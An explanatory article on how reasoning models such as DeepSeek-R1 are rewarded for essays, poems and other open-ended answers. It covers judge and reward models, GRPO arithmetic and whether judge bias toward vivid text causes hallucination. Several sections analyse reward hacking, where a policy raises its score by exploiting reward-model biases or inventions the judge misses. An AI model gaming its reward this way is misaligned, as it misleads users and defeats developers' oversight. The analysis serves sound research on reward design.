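# Rewarding open-ended writing in reasoning-model training: judge models, creativity and hallucination

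## Why can an essay or a poem not be scored like a mathematics answer?

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text, using trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which shifts its style towards what people like; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves it in subjects where a program can check the answer. This last kind of training contributes most to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers because training rewarded the chains that ended in correct answers.

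Developers can reward a model's work in mathematics and code by checking its answers. Essays, stories, role-play, translation, interpretation and open questions, grouped here as "humanities tasks", have no single checkable answer, so developers must get the reward from somewhere else, usually another language model.

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, went through both kinds of training. It also hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-trained model that DeepSeek had built on the same base model. One explanation is that the judge for humanities tasks rewarded imaginative text over accurate text, so R1 learned to write imaginatively. Whether that could be right depends on how rewards change a model's behaviour.

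### How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating a short loop many thousands of times. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more outputs, with some randomness so that they differ. A scorer gives each output a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a wide range of current methods as versions of this loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

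For each token in an output, the algorithm computes how to change the weights to make that token more likely, then multiplies the change by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining and imitation have the same form, with the coefficient fixed at 1 for every token, good or bad. Reinforcement learning instead uses a coefficient derived from the reward. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself, which discourages odd text that happens to score well.

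A reward is a number with no reason attached, and in the most common setup, all the tokens in an output share one reward. If a poem earns a high reward for its last stanza, training reinforces a clumsy line in the first stanza just as much. The same happens to a false date in an essay that scored well for its prose. Over thousands of outputs, the effect on clumsy lines should average out, since they appear in bad poems at least as often as in good ones. But training will still reinforce any feature that reliably accompanies high scores, whether or not anyone wanted it.

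### What a rule can check

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the standard example of a verifiable reward, which is a reward computed by a rule. For a mathematics problem, the model being trained must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compares that answer with the reference answer. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against a set of test cases. Outputs that keep their reasoning between the right tags also earn a format reward of equal weight. With only these rewards, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students.

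A rule that checks only the final answer is useful because it ignores style. An elegant solution and an ugly one earn the same reward if the boxed number is right, and good style can't make up for a wrong answer. The rule is also crude, because it ignores the steps and gives a lucky guess full reward. Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy raises its reward without improving at what the developers wanted to measure.

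Nobody has a rule for scoring a poem about rain the way a program can check a mathematics answer. Two excellent poems may not share a single line, so a program that used one as the answer key would mark the other wrong. A program can count lines, check a rhyme scheme or enforce a word limit, but a sonnet can pass all of those checks and still be lifeless. Two papers on training models to write stories, *StoryAlign* (2026) and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), contrast the clear ground truth of mathematics and code with the subjectivity of creative writing. Guo and colleagues also name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and they treat large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

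### Human ratings, judge models and reward models

The oldest substitute for a scoring rule is to ask people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI considered that quite high, and it is for this kind of comparison, but the people whose judgement defined the reward still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. Their prompts were a broad mix of everyday requests, and many were presumably easier to agree about than poems. People are also slow and expensive. A training run produces far more outputs than any team could read, which is why OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

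A judge model is an ordinary language model that a developer prompts to grade an output or pick the better of two. The prompt can ask for one overall verdict or supply a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. Judge models are faster and much cheaper than people and can give reasons in words, though Wu warns that automated feedback may be somewhat less interpretable, less general and less aligned with what people want.

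The remaining option is a reward model, which developers train on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for which is better. The label can come from a person or from a judge model. (DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward took the judge-model route, with DeepSeek-V3 supplying the verdicts.) A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has given way to one that outputs a single number. Its usual training loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

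$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, and $\phi$ is the model's weights, which training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the preference pairs. So the difference between two scores gives the probability that one answer beats the other. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two means about 88%. Training lowers the loss by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's.

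The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI had to set one by hand before starting reinforcement learning. The formula also has no term for truth, or for any quality that the labels don't capture. A reward model reproduces the judgements in its training data imperfectly. OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors who labelled their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. If the labels are biased towards some kind of writing, training does not separate that bias from merit.

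### Four poems and a tenth of a point

One step remains, from the reward to the coefficient in the update. DeepSeek-R1's training used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs (64 of them in the original experiments), and GRPO compares each with the rest of its group. The result is the advantage:

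$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the policy writes four poems about rain and a judge model scores them 4, 3, 3 and 2. The mean is 3. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

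| Poem | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −1.41 |

The update makes poems like A more likely and poems like D less likely. B and C contribute nothing to it, however good they are. The score of 4 means nothing on its own, because scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 would produce the same advantages, as would 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9. *DeepSeekMath* presents this relative scoring as a good match for reward models because they learn from comparisons.

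A judge that is equally generous to every output therefore does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the generosity. Any tendency to score one output differently from the others in its group remains. Suppose the four poems are equally good and the judge would give each a 3, except that it adds a tenth of a point for a striking metaphor, which only one poem has. The scores are now 3.1, 3, 3 and 3. The poem with the metaphor gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. That is a larger advantage than poem A got for scoring a whole point above B and C. The same tenth hardly matters where quality differs more. Added to poem A's score of 4, it raises the advantage only from 1.41 to 1.45. A slight bias in the judge therefore matters mostly when outputs are nearly tied, and the harm it can do depends on how often the policy produces such outputs.

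Mathematics avoids this problem because answers are scored only as right or wrong, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation has no smaller differences to magnify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates GRPO with five answers to one problem, three right and two wrong. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the mean is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.82 for each right answer and −1.22 for each wrong one.

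GRPO is unusual in dividing by the standard deviation, which causes this magnification. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes what training aims at. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the division, using a learned reward model and 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Leaving it out raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, as expected from the arithmetic. GPT-4o judged the writing, so the result shows that another judge model preferred the policy trained without the division, but human readers might not have.

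*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case for a system that recommends items to people. If the reward is the share of 40 respondents who named an item, and only one output in the group gets any reward, that output can receive the same advantage whether one respondent named its item or all 40 did. In the paper's experiments, one small model diverged under such rewards, while another trained normally once the researchers had controlled the length of its outputs.

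Judges also make random errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise, on the evidence that the same response can get different scores when only its presentation changes, and shows that enough noise will flip the sign of an advantage. Over a long run, random errors partly cancel because their direction varies between groups, whereas a consistent preference for metaphor keeps pushing the policy the same way. Dropping the division would reduce that bias to its real size but not remove it, and the policy would still be rewarded as if metaphor itself made writing better.

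### Where the checkable and the free run together

Most humanities tasks mix invention with claims about the world, in proportions that vary by prompt. The problems above would matter less if the tasks were pure invention, since an extra metaphor in a poem misleads nobody.

A short story about a lighthouse keeper is among the kinds of writing least bound by fact. The keeper, the storm and the drowned brother are all invented, as they should be. If the story has a real setting, a few of its claims can be checked, but readers forgive many inaccuracies.

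A biography of Marie Curie, by contrast, has to be factual. She was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, and a program could check each of those statements against a reference. The writer can choose what to include, how to order it and what tone to use, but cannot invent a remark Curie made to her sister or frost on the laboratory window one particular morning. Either detail would make the page more vivid, and a judge without sources might well mistake it for good research.

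An essay on the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 is harder to mark right or wrong than a mathematics answer. The date, the fires and the tsunami are facts, but how far the disaster shook European faith in a benevolent order is a matter of interpretation, and two good historians could judge it differently. The essay can fail by inventing a witness or by being so cautious that it argues nothing.

A single overall score for a piece of writing has to combine accuracy and appeal. If a model is trained on that score alone, a lively false sentence can earn the same reward as a lively true one. The two can in principle be kept separate, as when OpenAI's contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked hallucination as a separate yes or no.

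### Hallucination, embellishment and originality

Researchers use "hallucination" for more than one kind of failure. A factual hallucination is a false or made-up statement that the model presents as fact. A faithfulness hallucination is a statement, true or false, that the supplied source text does not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) made this distinction for language models, building on *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which had already separated knowledge of the source from knowledge of the world.

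*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful to the article and false. If a summary instead adds that the approval came in December, the addition is true, but it is still a faithfulness hallucination if the article gave no month. This kind of hallucination is called benign, meaning that it is true or reasonable and a reader would accept it.

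Factual hallucinations also come in two forms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, separates statements that contradict established knowledge, which it describes as the most common kind, from fabrication. Fabrication is probably the greater concern for humanities tasks, because Curie's invented remark to her sister contradicts no established knowledge. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts unverifiable information as a factual hallucination when the model presents it as fact, which seems the right rule for a biography.

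Researchers do not all use the term "hallucination" in the same way. Some surveys broaden unfaithfulness to include any departure from the user's instructions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a request for a story about a pirate, Captain Blackbeard, and his parrot Squawk. A story that made Squawk a monkey would count as unfaithful in this broad sense, even though no fact about the world is at stake. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used. On any sensible definition, the lighthouse keeper's drowned brother is not a hallucination, because nobody presents him as real.

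Embellishment is added detail, imagery or flourish that makes an answer more vivid, and it can be true, false or neither. The frost on Curie's window is an embellishment in either a poem or a biography, but in a biography it is also a factual hallucination.

Originality is how far an output differs from what the same model or other models usually write. People often confuse it with embellishment, but a policy that ends every poem with moonlight on still water can be ornate without being original, and six plain words can be original if no other model would have written them. A judge that scores one poem at a time can detect the moonlight but has little evidence that the other poems repeat it, so measuring originality requires a collection of outputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to decide whether two answers are essentially the same, then count how many of the others each answer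 differs from. In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which pun on the word "bug". Each punning joke differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 3/3.

### The explanation in three links

With these terms in place, the explanation for DeepSeek-R1's hallucinations comes down to three claims, all of which have to hold.

1. The judge favours imaginative text. Given a vivid answer with an invented detail and a plainer answer that is accurate, the judge model tends to score the vivid one higher. A taste for good prose is not enough for this, if the judge also marks down invention whenever it matters.
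2. The policy learns this. Training on those scores makes the policy more inventive in humanities tasks. GRPO can turn even a slight lean into a strong push, but a short training run, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, or larger differences in quality could all drown it out.
3. The habit spreads to factual answers. The same weights produce a poem about rain and an answer about the boiling point of ethanol, so an update on the one can alter the other. It does not have to: language models routinely learn to write differently for different prompts, and a policy might become more inventive in its stories while its answers to factual questions stay as they were.

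## How was DeepSeek-R1 rewarded for writing and other open-ended tasks?

DeepSeek-R1 is probably the best-documented case of a reasoning model trained on humanities tasks. Guo and colleagues published the recipe in *Nature* in September 2025, and their supplement includes the judge model's instructions. R1's training started from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The instruction-trained model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on the results. That reward model, not V3 itself, scored R1's essays and poems during reinforcement learning, so a bias in V3's judging could reach R1 through the reward only if the reward model had learned it.

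### Four stages from V3-Base to R1

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add machine-written text. But some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base's training data already included a fair amount of chatbot prose.

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained from V3-Base on rule-based rewards alone, was good at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open questions. DeepSeek designed R1's recipe to fix this, in four stages:

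1. In the "cold start", V3-Base learned to imitate thousands of chains of thought in a conversational, first-person style. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning this way, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results.
2. A first round of reinforcement learning used problems that a rule could check, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
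3. A second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems and 200,000 were not.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Rules scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored everything else, but only in the last 400 steps.

DeepSeek chose the style of the cold-start data for product reasons. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek wanted the model to write "I" because users find it more engaging. Guo and colleagues concede that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

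The third stage started again from V3-Base, not from the second stage's model. The first round of reinforcement learning therefore affected R1 only through the reasoning samples it had helped to produce. R1 could have acquired its habits on humanities tasks only from the fine-tuning examples of stage three and the reward model of stage four.

### Learning to write by imitation

The 200,000 non-reasoning samples covered writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. Some came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. The supplement lists 177,812 samples under "general", or 22% of the total. These samples average about 1,400 tokens, against more than 6,000 for mathematics, so they supplied only about 6% of the tokens in this stage.

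For some of these tasks, though not for greetings such as "hello", DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer. DeepSeek wanted short paragraphs, a natural tone, and reasoning that began with who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe no similar human check on the answers that V3 later compared for the reward model.

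The supplement prints one writing sample in full. The user asks for a short poem that ends with the words "was tentacles all along". The chain of thought settles on an undersea treasure hunt, compares two rhyme schemes, and includes a plan for vivid imagery and a final line that leaves a lasting impression. The resulting poem has two rhyming stanzas about divers who look for gold and find something else.

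All of this is appropriate in a poem, and one sample can't show how common such planning was. But it shows that R1 could have learned to aim for vividness by imitation, before any reward model had scored its writing. The newly written chains of thought could explain a difference between R1 and V3, unlike the answers DeepSeek reused, which V3 had also learned from.

### Turning V3's verdicts into a reward model

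For the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek took non-reasoning questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. Each question came with two candidate answers, which V3 compared four times. DeepSeek randomly labelled the answers "A" and "B" each time, in case V3 was biased towards one position. It then averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with an average difference greater than 1, which left 66,000 pairs.

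V3 chose from five verdicts. It could judge either answer significantly better or slightly better than the other, or call a tie. Guo and colleagues do not give the numerical scores for these verdicts, so the following example assumes the obvious scale, from +2 to −2. Suppose a user asks why the Lisbon earthquake mattered to European thought, and V3 compares answers P and Q.

| Query | Position of P | V3's verdict | Points for P |
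|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A significantly better | +2 |
| 2 | B | B slightly better | +1 |
| 3 | B | B significantly better | +2 |
| 4 | A | Tie | 0 |

The average is 1.25, so the pair stays in the dataset with P as the winner. If V3 had instead found P slightly better all four times, the average would be exactly 1.0 and DeepSeek would have dropped the pair, even though the verdicts would have been more consistent. On this mapping, a pair can stay only if V3 called one answer significantly better at least once.

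The filter works well against a bias towards one position. Even if a judge always rated the first answer significantly better, the average would exceed 1 only if the same answer happened to come first in all four queries, which has a one-in-eight chance. Any other split would bring the average down to 1 or 0. Repeating the query also reduces random error.

Changing the order of the answers does not cancel a preference for a quality such as vividness, because a vivid answer is vivid in either position. If V3 slightly favours vividness, the filter will remove pairs that differ in nothing else. But the same preference can move a vivid answer that was already slightly better into the "significantly better" range, so that the pair is kept. Conversely, an accurate, plain answer that should have won clearly may win only slightly. The filter then removes the pair, and the reward model loses an example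 in which accuracy beat style.

DeepSeek also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers comparable across the dataset, because a reward model can easily learn to score longer answers higher. The recipe doesn't balance imagery, confident tone or the number of specific details in the same way. If V3 tended to pick answers with more of any of these, the reward model could have learned to score such answers higher too.

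The reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added output layer that produces a score. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the data in batches of 256 pairs, or about 258 updates. The printed formula for the helpfulness reward takes two responses as input, but GRPO needs a separate score for each output. Presumably the formula describes training, where the loss compares two scores, and the model scored one response at a time when in use.

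Guo and colleagues do not say why they trained a reward model instead of continuing to use V3 as the judge, but the reason may have been the number of comparisons required. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the policy generated 16 outputs for each question. Comparing all 120 pairs of outputs, with four queries per pair, would take 480 comparisons per question, and V3 would write an explanation for each. A reward model needs only 16 short computations to score the same outputs.

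This saving had a drawback. DeepSeek had filtered out close comparisons, so the reward model learned only from pairs that V3 judged clearly different in quality. In reinforcement learning, however, it had to rank 16 attempts by the same policy at the same question, many of them presumably close in quality. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how much outputs vary, from 1.0 to 0.7 in this stage because higher values produced incoherent text. This probably made the outputs more alike. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in such groups, so unreliable distinctions between near-equal answers could have had a large effect on the updates.

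### What the score covered

The total reward in the final stage was a sum:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The first term is the rule-based reward for problems with a known answer. The second is the reward model's score plus a reward for correct formatting. The third is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A poem or an open question has no known answer, so the first term doesn't apply. If all 16 outputs use the right format and language, their format and language rewards are equal and cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Only the reward model's score then distinguishes the outputs, and no separate term measures whether an answer is true.

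DeepSeek trained a second reward model to judge safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general question belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scored the responses to it. The safety model read the whole output, including the chain of thought. The helpfulness model read only the final answer, because Guo and colleagues wanted to judge its usefulness to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning.

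That choice can hurt accuracy. Suppose R1 is writing a biography of Marie Curie, and its chain of thought includes a doubt about whether she made a certain remark. If the final answer then presents the remark as fact, the helpfulness model scores the confident sentence without access to the doubt. Because all the tokens in an output share one reward, a high score would also reinforce raising a doubt and then ignoring it.

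Guo and colleagues list creative writing, editing, factual question answering and role-play among the helpfulness questions for reinforcement learning, all scored by one reward model. The proposed explanation for R1's hallucinations is that a habit learned in imaginative writing spread to factual answers. But the reward model also scored some factual answers directly, with no reference to check them against. If it gave embellished answers higher scores, R1 could have learned to embellish facts from the factual questions themselves. If it penalised errors, the same training would have pushed R1 towards accuracy.

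(The supplement counts 66,000 of these questions, the same as the number of preference pairs. They may well be the same questions, in which case the reward model was scoring new answers to questions it had already seen in training.)

### The judge's instructions, clause by clause

Since the reward model imitated V3's verdicts, V3's instructions are the closest thing in the recipe to a definition of good writing. DeepSeek took their format from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares chatbots' answers. One of the final training stage's largest gains was on Arena-Hard, but some of that gain may have come from training on the benchmark's own criteria.

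After a line about impartiality, the instructions require V3 to write its own answer to the question before it judges the other two. This mainly helps with accuracy, because a judge that has worked out an answer is less likely to be impressed by a fluent wrong one. How well it works depends on what V3 knows, since V3 had no search engine or reference text. If V3 wrongly recalls the year of Curie's first Nobel Prize, a candidate with the same wrong year will look right. A poem about rain has no correct answer to check against, and comparing the candidates with V3's own poem might even favour the one more like it.

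Next, V3 has to compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes or inaccurate information. This is the instructions' most direct safeguard against factual errors. It should work best on errors that contradict something V3 has learned, such as a wrong birthplace. The invented remark from Curie to her sister would be missing from V3's own biography, but so would thousands of true details, so its absence is only weak evidence that the remark is false.

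V3 then considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. A "helpful" answer responds correctly to the prompt or follows its instructions. If the prompt is ambiguous, V3 should prefer an answer that asks for clarification to one that rests on assumptions. Both parts of this definition discourage invention. "Relevant" means that every part of the answer connects closely to the question, and "concise" rules out excess, so both count against decoration. A vivid sentence could still pass all three tests if it is short and on topic.

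After these criteria, V3 should consider the "creativity and novelty" of the answers "when needed". The condition matters because creativity is needed in a story but not in an answer about the boiling point of ethanol. V3 has to decide whether a task needs creativity, though, and the instructions don't cover mixed cases such as a biography. The clause also doesn't distinguish creativity in structure from creativity with facts, or specify what to do if the more creative answer is less accurate.

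The last criterion is "missing important information" that would have been worth including. It seems the most likely of the criteria to encourage additions to factual answers, because it favors the answer that covers more, and V3 may be unable to tell whether an extra detail is real. If one biography has a paragraph about Curie's letters from Paris and the other doesn't mention them, V3 could mark the second one down for the omission even if the letters are invented. The demand for conciseness counters this only by discouraging padding, and specific details rarely look like padding.

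The instructions also give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They favour asking the user for clarification when the prompt is unclear, but have no similar provision for when the writer doesn't know a fact. If a candidate answer leaves out a doubtful date or flags it as doubtful, V3 may count this as accuracy or as missing information.

V3 ends by explaining its decision and giving one of the five verdicts, but DeepSeek used only the verdict. Even if V3 noticed an invented detail and still preferred the answer for its style, the dataset would record only a win.

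The instructions emphasise accuracy more than imagination, since correctness appears early and more than once, and creativity only in a single conditional sentence. They therefore give little reason to think that DeepSeek asked for imaginative text at the expense of truth. If V3 did favour such text, the main cause would have to be how it applied the instructions, particularly to details it could not check.

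### V3 with a reference answer

DeepSeek also used V3 as a grader in stage three, with a very different prompt. Some of the reasoning problems had a reference answer that a simple rule could not match, perhaps because the same answer can take many forms. For these, V3 received the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and had to classify the last as correct or incorrect. A correct answer had to agree with the reference in both its reasoning and its conclusion, without errors or omissions. An incorrect one contained major errors or missed the point. (The two definitions leave a gap, since an answer with one minor error fits neither.)

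The prompt doesn't mention creativity, helpfulness or style, and V3 compares the answer with a fixed text instead of its own attempt. DeepSeek used V3's grades to select fine-tuning samples for R1, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. It kept the outputs graded correct and discarded the rest.

Guo and colleagues consider this kind of grading robust against reward hacking when the answer is short and well defined, such as a phrase or a single sentence. They found that it generalises poorly to open-ended and long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. V3 could still have checked a biography's dates and prizes against a reference text, but it could not have used that text to decide which of two biographies was better. DeepSeek's two prompts allowed only a check against a known answer or an overall comparison.

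### Why preference rewards came only in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek limited its use of reward models because Guo and colleagues found that more training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The final stage had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general questions and preference rewards.

Four hundred steps is few compared with the 10,400 DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The final stage kept most of the settings from the first round of reinforcement learning, where each step used 32 questions. If that number stayed the same, 400 steps could cover at most 12,800 questions, less than a fifth of the 66,000 available. The true figure must be lower if the batches still included reasoning problems.

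But a short run can still have a strong effect. For each general question, R1 still generated a group of outputs, and the update favoured some over others. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy probably did little to limit the change. Its coefficient was only 0.001 in the first round, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only recent drift. Guo and colleagues also report that the final stage mainly improved instruction following and user preference. A helpfulness reward should improve both, so the run was clearly long enough for the reward model to change R1's behaviour.

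A graph in the supplement shows the reward hacking over one training run of about 700 steps. The helpfulness reward rises while the model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. The graph's Codeforces axis runs from 28% to 36% of problems solved at the first attempt, so the loss was at most eight percentage points. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploiting biases or errors in the reward model.

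The graph is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't prove it. Programming performance might fall even if the reward model were perfect, because training on one kind of task can erode another. To show that the policy had fooled the reward model, we would want to see human ratings of the helpfulness answers fall while the reward model's scores for them rose. The graph doesn't include human ratings. It also doesn't measure factual accuracy, so it can't show whether the policy was raising its score by making things up.

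It is still useful evidence on whether training effects spread from one kind of task to another. The reward was for helpfulness, but the model got worse at competitive programming, which is scored by running tests rather than by readers' taste. If a reward for general answers can make a model worse at code, it could plausibly make the model worse at recalling facts. The explanation for R1's hallucinations requires a stronger claim, that the model learned a habit of embellishment and did not just suffer general damage to its abilities.

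Guo and colleagues admit that they had no dependable reward for writing, and that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. For R1, they therefore relied mainly on supervised examples for such tasks and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. They regard fine-tuning as crucial for creative writing and open-ended questions, where a good reward is difficult to define. By this account, R1 learned much of its writing from examples and was later adjusted using the reward model.

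### DeepSeek's rewards after R1

DeepSeek has since changed most of this design. Its V3.2 model, which DeepSeek (2025) announced in December 2025 as a reasoning-first model for agents, still had a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the next generation, describes two changes relevant to writing.

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, it writes rubrics for the training questions and uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it gives a score. The policy itself is the reward model, so the same network writes and grades the answers, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve it at both. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

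A rubric could address one weakness of the R1 recipe by making accuracy a separate item instead of one consideration behind an overall verdict. This helps only if the rubric includes such an item and the grader can recognise a false claim. In the new design, if the model writes a false date because its weights encode the wrong one, it will probably accept the same date when it grades. R1's recipe already had a milder form of this problem, because V3 and R1 were both trained from V3-Base and had learned most of their facts from the same text.

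The second change concerns how the reward reaches the final model. R1's last stage trained one policy on reasoning problems and general questions together. For V4, DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models in different domains, each with its own fine-tuning and GRPO rewards, and then merges their abilities into a single model through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own outputs. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the specialists and reduces the difference:

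$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ out of $N$, and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. DeepSeek wants the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the programming specialist on code.

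This arrangement might have prevented the damage shown in the Codeforces graph. A programming specialist is not trained to raise a helpfulness score, so it can keep its skill and the student can learn from it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the method avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning. The method offers less protection against embellishment that begins within a specialist. If a specialist for general questions had learned to invent details, the student would be trained to copy its choices token by token, which is a much more detailed signal than a single score for a whole answer.

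DeepSeek (2026) credits the benchmark results of V4.1-Flash, announced in September 2026, to new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If the expanded reinforcement learning includes humanities tasks, DeepSeek is now relying on a model's grading of its own writing for much longer than the 400 steps to which it limited R1's reward models.

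## Why might a judge model prefer an invented detail to an accurate answer, and does it?

DeepSeek's instructions to V3 gave accuracy more weight than imagination. If V3 still favoured invented details, the most likely reason is that it failed to detect some of them. An invented quotation makes an answer more vivid and apparently more complete, which a judge can always see, but the judge can lower the score for the falsehood only if it detects it. Even a judge that gives accuracy a high weight could therefore reward invention if it misses enough false details.

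### The price of being caught

Suppose a user asks why the Lisbon earthquake mattered, and the policy writes four answers. Two are accurate, one plain and one dull. The other two are vivid, and each contains a made-up quotation from a survivor. The judge detects only one of the made-up quotations. The scores here are illustrative.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
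| Plain and accurate | 7.0 | +1.0 | +0.56 |
| Vivid, invention missed | 7.6 | +1.6 | +0.90 |
| Accurate but dull | 6.4 | +0.4 | +0.22 |
| Vivid, invention caught | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1.68 |

The mean score is 6.0 and the standard deviation is about 1.78. GRPO reinforces the missed invention more than the plain, accurate answer, but its largest adjustment is against the invention the judge caught. If the judge had missed both inventions and given each a 7.6, the plain answer's advantage would have dropped from +0.56 to −0.30. Training would then discourage an accurate answer only because the judge had missed the inventions in other answers.

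Compared with the plain answer, an invention gains 0.6 if the judge misses it and loses 4.0 if the judge catches it. If $p$ is the share of inventions that the judge catches, invention raises the average score when

$$0.6\,(1-p) > 4.0\,p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{0.6}{4.6} \approx 0.13$$

On these numbers, inventing details lowers a model's reward on average if the judge catches more than about 13% of them. That threshold is low, which counts against the idea that judges reward invention.

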